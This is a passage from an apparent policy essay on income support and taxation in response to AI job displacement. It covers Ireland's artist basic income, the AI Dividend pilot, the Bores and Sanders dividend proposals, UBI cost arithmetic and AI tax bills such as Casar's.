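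OpenResearch's American recipients had spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The contrast with the Irish result is not very surprising, because the Irish scheme selected people who already had work they wanted to do more of, even at poor pay. A literary translator might respond as the Irish artists did, but a developer who has lost a job maintaining payroll software probably wouldn't keep maintaining it without pay.

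What happened to recipients' earnings is less clear. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*, which summarises a study by the consultancy Alma Economics, reports that monthly income from art rose by over €500 while other earnings fell by around €280. Recipients also drew €100 a month less in welfare. In *What happens when you give artists free money?*, Sanders and Piggott (2026) subtract both losses from the gain and conclude that recipients were about €120 a month better off, not counting the basic income itself.

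But the yearly totals in the same government release imply that recipients earned, on average, only about €300 a month more from art and €270 a month less from other work, so their total earnings barely changed. Part of the fall in welfare was also automatic, because the payment counted as income in the means tests.

New York State gave 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months in a similar programme. *Testing the empirical validity of the work preference labor supply model* (2026) found that recipients spent 3.9 hours a week more on art and 2.4 hours less on other work, and earned less from both. That study compared recipients with matched artists, a weaker method than Ireland's lottery. Still, the two results suggest that a regular payment gives artists more time for art but can't be relied on to raise their earnings.

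A guaranteed €325 a week for Irish artists neither raised nor lowered the average price of their commissions, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*. This is discouraging for freelance translators who hope that a basic income would let them refuse badly paid work, because the artists were in a good position to hold out for higher fees.

Wellbeing improved most clearly. Recipients were 15 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to have felt depressed or downhearted, and 16 points less likely to have felt anxious. The share of recipients who couldn't afford two or more basic items fell from over 56% to almost 30%, which was still about twice the national rate.

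Sanders and Piggott praise the trial's rigour and credit its very low dropout rate to the generous payments for completing surveys. The survey answers may still be unreliable for two reasons. Everyone in the comparison group knew they had missed out on €325 a week, so disappointment may have lowered their scores, as it may have in the German trial. Recipients also knew that the government would use the surveys to decide whether to continue the scheme.

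### How much of the official benefit is wellbeing

The government's headline figure is that each €1 of public money produced €1.39 in benefits. Adding up the yearly figures behind it gives the following totals:

| Item | € million |
|---|---|
| Recipients' improved wellbeing | 79.9 |
| Value of the art to audiences | 16.9 |
| Additional income from art | 21.8 |
| Lost income from other work | −19.2 |
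| Tax on the additional income | 0.9 |
| **Total benefits** | **100.4** |
| **Net cost to the state** | **72.0** |

Wellbeing makes up 80% of the scheme's benefits. Without it, each €1 spent returned about 28 cents. Economists commonly value wellbeing by estimating how much extra income would raise a person's life satisfaction by the same amount, and these estimates vary widely. The scheme would still break even if the true value were a third lower than Alma Economics assumed, but not if it were half.

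The wellbeing gain averages about €13,300 a year for each of the 2,000 recipients over three years, compared with a yearly payment of €16,900 before tax. Much of the estimated benefit is that people with low and erratic incomes feel much better when they have more money. That is a good argument for paying them, but it applies equally to a translator who has lost half of last year's orders, so it doesn't show that artists should come first.

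### What replaced the pilot

The pilot was due to end in August 2025. The government extended it to February 2026 and then made the scheme permanent, but not the payments to individual artists. Under the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application*, 2,000 artists chosen by lottery will again receive €325 a week for three years. Each artist can receive the payments for at most three years out of six. The payments will then shrink over three months before they stop, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme*.

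Tabachnikoff (2026) reported in *Successful applicants to Basic Income for the Arts scheme will be contacted* that officials had notified up to 750 people in a first batch in October. A second batch followed in November. The government has promised to make the first payments before the end of the year and backdate them to September.

The new rules are stricter. Applicants need three proofs, at least two of them from Irish organisations, and recipients must prove every year that they are still working artists. They may have to repay the money if they can't. The department also bars applicants from using AI to fill in the form.

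The guidelines no longer list eligible occupations, so they neither admit nor exclude translators by name. A literary translator with a credited book and an Arts Council grant could probably assemble three proofs, but would still have to persuade officials that translation is an artistic practice. The thirteen organisations whose membership counts as proof include writers' bodies but no translators' association. The pilot accepted invoices as evidence, but the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026) rules them out, which makes applying harder for freelancers whose work is documented mostly by invoices.

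### The AI Dividend

The American scheme, the AI Dividend, is much smaller. What We Will, a group that campaigns for tech workers, runs it with the Fund for Guaranteed Income, through the fund's AI Commons Project. It is unrelated to the "AI dividend" that the New York politician Alex Bores later proposed, described in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The first payments went out in late March 2026. By May the scheme had nearly 50 participants, according to Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026).

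The organisers started with $300,000 and wanted to distribute $3 million within a year, mostly by persuading the big AI companies to contribute. The initial money would cover $1,000 a month for 25 people for a year, or 50 people for six months, with nothing left for staff or teaching. This may be why payments were first reported as lasting a year, while Nicholas Salazar, who runs the fund, later said six to twelve months. With $3 million, the scheme could pay 250 people for a year.

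Applicants fill in a survey about how AI has affected their work, and the AI Commons Project team assesses applications as they arrive. Kaitlin Cort, a software engineer who founded What We Will, taught programming and saw many of her students struggle to find jobs. She has stressed that the scheme also covers copywriters, journalists, call-centre staff and people who label data for AI companies. But many of the first recipients were low-income tech workers, according to a passage from Brian Merchant's newsletter that porcoesphino reposted on a discussion forum.

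Early coverage called the money "no-strings", while later coverage described a retraining programme. The organisers' own statements fit both descriptions. Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month* quotes Salazar as saying that the scheme "combines cash with reskilling". He also told Business Insider that the scheme was conditional, but the condition he gave was that AI had displaced the worker, and he did not mention a duty to attend classes.

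The training is mostly mentoring and projects with real users that participants can put on a CV. One participant, Dean Grey, was a truck driver before he attended several coding bootcamps, worked a short contract, and then applied for hundreds of jobs without success. He is now building a chatbot that advises newly unemployed people on benefits and healthcare. Grey called the monthly payments "such a boon" and valued the structure and companionship, though he said the curriculum was still developing.

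The organisers are also working with about 270 people whom Oracle laid off. Fewer than 50 participants receive money, so most of these people must be getting other kinds of help. Cort said that many had spent years on one part of an old Java program and had little experience of newer tools. A trial as long as Ireland's wouldn't help them much if they only wanted time to carry on as before. Ireland pays artists to stay in their occupation, whereas the AI Dividend is supposed to get people into another job. Cort has said that for some this may mean healthcare or a skilled trade.

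The only evidence of results is personal accounts like Grey's. According to Moneywise, the organisers plan to collect data on how the money helps, but they choose recipients by assessment rather than by lottery, so there is no natural comparison group. Fifty people would be too few anyway, since the German trial's employment result was uncertain even with 107 recipients.

### Why neither scheme is a basic income

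The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) added a notice to its item on the AI Dividend saying that the scheme does not meet its definition of a basic income. A basic income goes to everyone, but the AI Dividend pays only people its organisers judge to have lost work to AI, and it stops within a year. Salazar agrees that it isn't a universal basic income.

Ireland's government says that its scheme is not a universal basic income. BIEN's overview had expressed concern that the permanent version would select people by financial need and move even further from the idea, but the government decided against a means test. Mureithi (2026), in *Beyond Project Grants*, similarly objects to calling Sydney's new grants to 40 artists a basic income, since each artist gets a single payment of $25,000.

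The label "basic income" matters because people cite these schemes as evidence for a universal payment. They can show how the money affects recipients, but selecting those recipients is a large part of how the schemes work, and a universal payment involves no selection.

### Proving that AI took the job

Officials can check, at least roughly, whether someone is an artist, because artists have contracts, books and exhibitions to show. Losing work to AI is harder to document, because a person would have to show why they weren't given work. An agency that stops sending orders to a translator rarely explains why. A graduate who can't find a first programming job may have only rejections, which don't give reasons either.

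Asking employers whether AI caused a layoff would help only a little. Some have reason to exaggerate AI's part, which Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* calls "AI washing", and others have reason to hide it. A benefit that depended on the employer's word would treat two equally unlucky developers differently. It would also change what employers say. If the state paid, a company could cite AI to help its departing staff, and if employers had to pay, hardly any would admit that AI was the cause.

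A team that knows the industry can read fifty surveys and make sensible judgments, but a national programme would need written rules, an appeals process and some defence against false claims. Even investigators for America's Trade Adjustment Assistance, who could at least look for imports or a factory abroad, needed a lot of discretion.

Ireland's approach suggests that a government could avoid this problem by paying people according to their occupation. It could declare that AI has damaged the whole occupation of translation and let any established translator claim, without asking what happened to each order. Some people would get money for losses that had nothing to do with AI. There would also be arguments over borderline cases, similar to that of biographers, whom Ireland's list excludes. Sanders and Piggott point out that paying people for their choice of career may draw more people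 into it, which would be perverse in a shrinking occupation. Requiring several years of past earnings would prevent that, but it would also shut out graduates.

Another approach is to strengthen the safety net for people who lose a job for any reason, as the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends. *Resilient by Design* proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, along with a small universal payment that could grow if jobs became scarce everywhere. The measures for displaced workers would still need a test of whether AI caused the job loss.

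Paying every American would cost far more than paying only workers displaced by AI. A payment of $1,000 a month to every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of the current federal budget, according to an estimate in Semafor. Paying the same amount for a year for each of the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November would cost about $1.7 billion. If the true number were ten times higher, the cost would be about $17 billion, less than 0.5% of the cost of paying everyone.

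Paying everyone who is laid off, whatever the cause, would still cost far less than a universal payment. If 20 million Americans lost jobs in a year and each received the full $12,000, the total would be $240 billion, about a fifteenth of the cost of paying everyone. The actual cost would be lower because many would soon find work. A government could therefore support laid-off employees without determining whether AI caused each layoff and without paying the whole country. But a layoff benefit would miss freelance translators whose orders have halved and graduates whom nobody hired, while a universal payment would reach both groups.

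## The universal income and AI dividend proposals of 2026

In 2026 several American politicians and AI executives proposed a universal payment or something like one. Most would start it only if AI damaged employment far more than it has so far. Several would rather give people a share in AI companies than a fixed sum.

### Bores's AI dividend

Alex Bores, a New York State legislator and former software engineer, published his plan for an AI dividend in April 2026 while running for Congress. According to his policy memo, quoted by Axios, payments would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores names three possible triggers: a sustained fall in labour force participation (the share of people who have a job or are looking for one), "wage compression" in the affected industries, and rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth.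 The money would fund direct payments, training and education, and public oversight of AI.

Bores compares the dividend to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. But a fire insurance policy specifies what it covers and how much it pays. Bores's article doesn't set a threshold for any of the triggers or make clear whether one of them would be enough. It also doesn't specify how large the payments would be or how the money would be divided among the three uses.

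The triggers would probably miss much of the harm to translators and programmers so far. A translator whose orders have halved is still in the labour force, and so is a computer science graduate who works in a shop. Base pay in exposed occupations has hardly changed, and wage statistics for employees don't cover freelancers' rates. Labour force participation also falls as a population ages, so a trigger based on it would have to exclude people near retirement. Bores wants the programme to start automatically, but somebody would still have to decide how much of a rise in productivity came from AI.

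Part of the funding would come from a tax on AI usage and from changes to the tax code that make hiring cheaper and labour-saving AI more expensive. The more unusual source is a set of warrants in the leading AI companies, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. If a share trades at $100 and the warrant lets the government buy it at $300, the government profits only if the price passes $300. At $500, it makes $200 a share. Bores reasons that the companies will become that valuable only by replacing a great deal of human labour, which is when people would most need the money. That may be wrong, because competition could make AI so cheap that it replaces translators everywhere while its makers earn little. The warrants would then be worthless during mass displacement.

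Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39% when 85% had been counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). City & State (2026) reports that a campaign group linked to OpenAI spent roughly $8 million against him, while groups linked to Anthropic and one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent around $18 million supporting him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) therefore warns against reading the defeat as a simple victory for the industry's money. The defeat is also little evidence about the dividend's popularity, since the AI companies opposed Bores mainly over safety regulation.

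### What the heads of AI companies propose

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a UBI. He wrote that long-term income support would probably be necessary if displacement was large and "permanently drives down the demand for labor". Even then, he had in mind "a significant fraction of the labor force" rather than everyone. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) omits the condition about displacement, though the article includes it. Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026) quotes the passage in full.

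His first steps are more modest. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, lists tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance. Fortune (2026) adds better data on displacement to the list. The incentives would give employers a reason to keep workers, while a UBI would leave their reasons to automate unchanged. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* follows a similar order, putting expanded unemployment insurance first for the less extreme of two scenarios. It mentions basic income only for "unprecedented levels of unemployment", alongside public wealth funds and shared equity, and says the company is less certain about the right answers in that case.

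Sam Altman, who funded OpenResearch's trial of $1,000 a month, no longer thinks fixed payments alone would be enough, according to Knight's account of his May 2026 interview with The Atlantic. He now prefers a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a claim on AI computing capacity. A share is attractive because its value grows with the industry, but it would also shrink in a crash.

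Elon Musk's proposal is the most ambitious and the least detailed. He expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years and promises a "universal high income", with no poverty and so no need to save. Knight's article gives no amount, tax or starting date. Unlike Musk, a developer who took the advice and stopped saving would be in serious trouble if the forecast was wrong.

President Trump told reporters that he was exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, and that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Saunders in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*.

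### Sanders's fund

Senator Bernie Sanders has put the ownership idea into a bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) explains that any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would give half its shares to a public fund. Companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest, and the government would take a stake only in the AI part. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* says this money would go to direct payments and other measures, such as health care, education and housing.

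LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites an estimate of $7 trillion for the government's stake. At that valuation, the fund would pay out $350 billion a year. Split equally among the roughly 270 million American adults, that would be about $1,300 each per year, or 11% of a $12,000 basic income.

Even that assumes the shares keep their value. Young technology companies rarely pay large dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments. LPE Project argues that the stake is so large that regular sales would not weaken the public's influence. This would hold for some years, but selling 5% of its shares annually would reduce the fund's stake from 50% to about 30% in a decade.

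The economist Dean Baker, usually an ally of Sanders, argues in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the Trump administration has shown why federal involvement in running private businesses is often a bad idea. Most Americans seem less worried. In a June 2026 poll, about seven in ten said AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to such a fund (Fortune, 2026).

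Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, give two good reasons to prefer public shareholdings to a tax on profits. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, but giving up the shares would face more obstacles. Companies also work hard to reduce their taxable profits to leave more money for their shareholders, who would now include the public. They also see a practical difficulty in deciding what counts as an AI company when nearly every large business uses AI, which applies directly to Sanders's bill.

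### What $12,000 for every adult would cost

None of these proposals comes with a firm payment per person, so Andrew Yang's $12,000 a year remains a useful benchmark:

gross cost = 270 million adults × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

The payment would take 62% of the about $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. Semafor's estimate of $3.7 trillion is higher because it covers every American, not only adults. Dynan and colleagues use a larger payment of $15,000 per person, slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone. They put the cost at over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

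The net cost is lower, because the government could take the payment back from people who don't need it. Suppose, for illustration, that higher taxes recovered the full $12,000 from the best-paid fifth of adults, and half of it on average from the next two-fifths:

net cost = $3.24 trillion − (54 million × $12,000) − (108 million × $6,000) ≈ $1.94 trillion

This is 37% of federal revenue. The government would still have to find that money by raising high earners' taxes by more than the $12,000 they receive, taxing companies or cutting other programmes. Recovering the payment from more people would reduce the net cost further, but those people would keep less of each extra dollar they earned. The negative income tax trials suggest that some of them would work less.

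A basic income of this size would now require 62% more federal revenue, though critics often claim it would nearly double federal taxes. That claim goes back to a 2019 review by two Berkeley economists, Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, and it was about right for 2017, the year they used. The payment would then have cost around $3 trillion, about 90% of the $3.3 trillion the government collected. Since then, the adult population has grown by about 7% and federal revenue by almost 60%, through inflation and economic growth, while the benchmark has stayed at $12,000. Because $12,000 buys less than it did, a payment with the same purchasing power would now be nearly $16,000 and would require a little over 80% more revenue. These percentages are based on the gross cost, so they leave out whatever taxes would recover.

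### Could growth from AI pay for it?

Amodei argues that fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. Dynan and colleagues tested this claim by projecting the US federal budget over 30 years in four scenarios. They started from official forecasts, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%, and added different effects of AI. They don't say how likely each scenario is.

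| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Workers lost | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| 3. Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | About 49 points lower |
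| 4. Permanent job loss | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

In the first scenario, GDP ends up 16% higher than forecast, and the budget improves without any change in the law. But 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Congress has usually kept most other spending roughly stable as a share of GDP, so Dynan and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement is an illusion.

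When the gains go only to the top fifth of households, the Treasury collects more tax, because those households pay an average rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. The other four-fifths get nothing from the growth unless the government shares it. In this case, Dynan and colleagues suggest more progressive taxes, wider means-tested benefits, or free services such as job training and pre-school education.

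The third scenario is closest to what programmers and translators seem to be facing. AI displaces one occupation after another, and although new jobs appear, displaced workers struggle to find ones that match their skills. At any given time, about 3 million more people are out of work than would be otherwise, which exceeds the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs that the United States lost to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007. Dynan and colleagues consider unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining for these workers. They first consider a UBI in the fourth scenario, in which roughly 10 million people lose work permanently.

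That scenario has twice the growth of the second but no greater reduction in debt, because the extra income goes entirely to capital, which the United States taxes lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 10% on the returns from new investment and 28% on other capital income. The average is 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for evasion. If the income went to both workers and owners in the top fifth, and the government taxed it at their usual 25.9%, debt would fall by 94 points.

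These figures give a rough estimate of how much of a UBI AI-driven growth could fund. After ten years of the fourth scenario, GDP is about 9% higher than without AI. A 15% tax on that increase raises 1.35% of GDP, while $12,000 for every adult costs about 10%. If the payment grows with the economy, the extra revenue covers only about an eighth of it. After 30 years, when GDP is 35% higher, the revenue covers about two-fifths, or about two-thirds at the 25.9% tax rate. Growth on this scale could eventually finance a large basic income, but only if Congress taxed capital much more heavily. Support for anyone displaced in the first decade would depend on ordinary taxes.

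Many people who lost work permanently would want more than money. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67% thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. Asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% a UBI. The economists think the best candidate for such jobs is caring for old people and children, because much of it needs little training or equipment, though an unemployed developer might well not want to do it.

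### A model of the long run, and Alaska's dividend

A permanent UBI could also change how much people invest in their own and their children's skills, which a three-year trial can't reveal. In a 2024 paper, the economists Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández studied this with a model of the American economy. In the model, parents decide how much to spend on their children's education, and taxes pay for a UBI at the poverty line. Higher taxes reduce the financial benefit of a degree, so fewer people get one. A less skilled workforce earns less, so tax rates have to rise again to fund the payments.

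Most adults in the model would vote for the UBI when it was introduced, especially older workers without a degree, who get the payments and have already finished their education. Later generations would be better off without it. Daruich and Fernández also tried a version in which automation makes people more likely to lose the ability to work. In that case, a temporary UBI could help current workers whose skills become obsolete while younger people train for something else.

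The result depends on education continuing to raise earnings. If AI makes a computer science degree much less valuable, a UBI that discourages people from getting one does less harm. The payroll data on young graduates make this a serious possibility for programmers, but it is less plausible for education in general. If AI created new skilled work, a model in which people stop learning would be a poor guide.

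Alaska provides the best evidence on a permanent payment to everyone. Since 1982 it has paid each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. Their study, published in 2022, found no effect on overall employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, but residents' extra spending created jobs in local shops and services.

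The study measures effects on the whole local economy, which none of the cash trials could do. But the dividend was $1,000 in 2025, a twelfth of Yang's proposal, and few people can give up a job for that. Oil revenue also funded it, so Alaskans didn't face the higher taxes that cause the harm in Daruich and Fernández's model. Alaska shows that a small, permanent dividend is workable, and supporters of Sanders's fund can fairly cite it as a precedent, since that fund's payments would be similar in size.

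### A payment that keeps up with the economy

Any lasting UBI needs a rule for how it grows. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a fixed sum would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. For example, a $12,000 payment is 20% of an average income of $60,000. If incomes grow by 5% a year and the payment doesn't, it will be less than 5% of the average income after 30 years.

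Tying the payment to prices would preserve what it buys, but recipients would still fall further behind everyone else. Tying it to wages wouldn't help if AI held wages down while profits soared. Growiec and colleagues compare the options by adding up a country's income after tax. In simplified notation:

income = (1 − t₁)(1 − f₁) × capital income + (1 − t₂) × wages + (1 − t₃)(1 − f₃) × AI income + UBI

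Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the tax rates on each kind of income, and f₁ and f₃ are the shares of capital and AI that foreigners own. Capital includes computers and robots, while AI income comes from the software itself.

Growiec and colleagues focus on a future where AI can do every essential task. Software is easy to copy, but it needs computers and robots to run on, and these take time and materials to build. Nearly all income would therefore eventually go to the owners of these scarce machines, and the shares going to wages and software would shrink towards zero. A UBI tied to capital income and funded by a tax on capital would keep pace with the economy. If a UBI relied on a tax on AI services, as Bores's dividend partly does, its tax base would eventually shrink relative to the rest of the economy.

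The owners of capital would have a strong incentive to lobby for slower increases in payments. Growiec and colleagues therefore see advantages in "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the capital, so that payments rise without a yearly political fight. The scheme would have to bar people from selling their shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Altman's wealth fund and Sanders's bill are both forms of universal basic capital.

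Dividend payments can fall, which is a drawback for someone who has to pay rent. Alaska's dividend dropped from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. A translator whose income already varies with irregular orders would probably prefer a smaller, steadier payment.

### Targeted help or a payment for everyone

The main argument for helping only those who lose work is that it costs less. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 3 million people displaced in Dynan and colleagues' third scenario would cost $120 billion. That is less than 4% of the gross cost of paying every adult $12,000, and each displaced person would receive more than three times as much. Even in the fourth scenario, with 10 million people out of work, the same payments would cost $400 billion.

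Unemployment insurance is the obvious way to deliver such payments because it already exists and officials don't have to establish whether AI caused a layoff. But it would currently do little for a programmer. American states generally pay about half of the former wage for 26 weeks, up to a cap. California has long set its cap at $450 a week, so a laid-off developer in San Francisco could receive at most $11,700, about what Yang's basic income would provide in a year. Congress could raise the cap and extend the payments, but people look for work less urgently when benefits last longer. Dynan and colleagues suggest requiring training or a similar effort in return.

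Coverage is harder to fix. During the pandemic, Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to people the system normally excludes, including the self-employed. Dynan and colleagues note that unemployment is difficult to define for such workers. In a lockdown it was fairly clear that a freelancer had lost work, but a translator who gets fewer and lower-paid orders every month never becomes unemployed on a particular date. Graduates looking for a first job wouldn't qualify either.

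Supporters of a universal payment can answer that these gaps are important, since the evidence of displacement is strongest for freelancers and entrants. They can also fairly object to comparisons that use the gross cost. If the tax system takes a UBI back from high earners, most of the money goes to people with low incomes, much as it does with a targeted benefit. But nobody has to apply, prove a loss or wait for a decision, and the payment doesn't stop when someone finds a job. Programmes that include everyone may also last longer. Dynan and colleagues observe that Americans protect Social Security partly because they don't regard it as welfare.

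This reply is weaker if a UBI replaces existing benefits to save money. Hoynes and Rothstein found that a much larger share of the money would then go to middle-income people and to adults without children or disabilities than under current programmes. Some disabled people and poor families would be worse off so that employed developers could receive a payment that the government would mostly have to tax back.

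At the current scale of displacement, the case for targeted help is stronger than the case for a UBI. Most Americans haven't lost work to AI, and $12,000 is too little for most of those who have. Better unemployment insurance would do more for laid-off programmers at a small fraction of the cost, though freelance translators would still need a benefit tied to their declared income. If displacement became so widespread that a large share of the population qualified for targeted help, targeting would save less and a UBI would make more sense.

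*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues that uncertainty about AI should not stop governments from helping workers today. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting programmes such as wage insurance or a public investment fund on a small scale and expanding them if conditions worsen. Congress could also pass automatic triggers in advance. Their example triggers, persistently high unemployment and a rising share of income going to capital, are easier to measure than most of Bores's, though neither would detect a decline in one occupation.

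### Countries that can't tax the AI companies

All of these proposals assume that a government can tax AI companies or their owners, but many governments can't. India and the Philippines earn a great deal from software and office work for foreign clients, but most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Growiec and colleagues represent this problem in their equation with the foreign-owned shares f₁ and f₃. As those shares rise, more of the income from AI goes abroad and less remains for the government to tax and redistribute. They add that measured inequality within such a country might even fall, because the richest beneficiaries of AI live elsewhere.

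One idea is to base companies' contributions on their sales in each country, so that they couldn't avoid payment by moving their headquarters. That would let the Philippines collect money when a local bank buys an AI service, but it would not help with lost exports. If an American publisher stops hiring translators in Manila and uses an American AI model instead, there is no sale in the Philippines to tax. The Philippines loses the translators' earnings and the tax on them, while any new profit arises in the United States.

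Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that full automation would require a worldwide basic income. No international body has the power to collect taxes to fund one. Bores and Sanders both promise their dividends to Americans, so people in Manila or Bangalore would receive none of the money, even though part of it could come from profits on work they used to do.

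## Taxes on AI meant to save jobs

Paying people who lose work to AI does little to stop employers from replacing more workers. Several Democrats in Congress therefore want to tax AI, partly to slow automation and partly to pay for new jobs. In August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas congressman and labour organiser, introduced one of the most detailed bills. It would tax AI providers and use the money to hire people for work such as child care and house building.

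### Casar's tax and jobs programme

AI providers bill their larger customers by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposed tax that would start at 2% of the value of a company's tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is greater. A company with tokens worth $10 billion and AI revenue of $8 billion would owe $240 million, because 3% of its revenue is more than the $200 million due on its tokens. A company that gave its AI away to attract customers would still owe tax on the tokens.

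The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a charge per token instead. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarises the objections. Providers write the software that splits text into tokens, so they could lower the count without reducing the work the AI does. Prices per token have also fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge would soon far exceed the price of the AI. A tax set as a percentage of the tokens' value avoids both problems, though officials would have to estimate a market price for tokens that are not sold.

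The tax rates in Casar's bill would rise once unemployment passed 5%. The bill's measure of unemployment includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. This measure is usually a few tenths of a point above the headline rate, which was 4% in November, so the starting rates would apply now.

All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, lists 17 fields, from health care to local news, in which states, schools, charities and others could get grants to hire people. The jobs would be full-time (at least 30 hours a week), with good health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Jobs like these could go to a freelance translator or a new graduate, neither of whom can normally claim unemployment insurance.

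The bill is a long way from becoming law. Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August, and it went to two House committees. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Casar will have to introduce it again.

The programme would also start small. The starting rate would raise $3 billion from each $100 billion of AI revenue, enough to employ 40,000 people if each job cost $75,000 a year including benefits. That is less than a third of the job cuts employers attributed to AI from January to November.

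Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was planning a similar tax in February, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). It would apply to AI companies' revenue, with higher rates on larger amounts, and companies couldn't deduct it from their taxable profits. The money would pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and help state and local governments hire displaced workers. A second bill would make federal agencies put employment first in their decisions if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Casar gives retraining a smaller part, arguing in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that it would achieve little during mass unemployment unless the government also created jobs.

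Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, would spend more of the money on existing support. It would tax AI and digital advertising to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*).

### Does the tax code reward replacing workers?

Casar argues that companies get a tax break when they automate a job, because they pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI. An American employer pays 7.65% of most wages in payroll tax, or about $10,200 a year on the median developer's salary of $133,080. If an AI system did the same job for $30,000 a year, the employer would save that $10,200 and pay at most $900 under Casar's 3% tax. The AI tax would need a rate of about 34% to match the payroll tax.

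The argument fits freelance translators less well. A publisher that replaces one with AI saves no payroll tax, because it paid none on the translator's fees, although freelancers have to charge enough to cover their own.

The best-known academic case for Casar's view is a 2020 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They estimated that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25 to 34%, counting workers' income tax as well as payroll taxes, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. They concluded that this encouraged companies to automate even where machines were hardly better than people. But they preferred to tax labour less and capital more, and recommended a special tax on automation only if that broader reform proved impossible.

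The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes taxes aimed at particular industries, replies that the tax code doesn't favour automation. Companies can deduct workers' pay in full from their taxable profits, while they have historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. The Tax Foundation is right about business deductions but leaves out payroll tax and workers' income tax, which account for most of the gap that Acemoglu and his co-authors found. Its argument is also weaker now that companies can generally deduct equipment immediately. This difference in timing never applied to AI subscriptions, which businesses deduct in the same year, like wages.

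A tax on revenue, unlike a tax on profits, can raise money from AI companies that make no profit. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so AI could shrink the main source of revenue years before its makers owed any tax on profits. Ramzanali, who endorsed Casar's bill, lists many alternatives, including taxes on layoffs and equal tax rates for labour and capital.

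Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings warn that a tax specifically on AI would slow adoption without raising enough to fix the public finances. They would rather reform taxes on capital in general, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Casar considers slower adoption partly an advantage, because it gives workers time to adapt.

### The AI layoff trap

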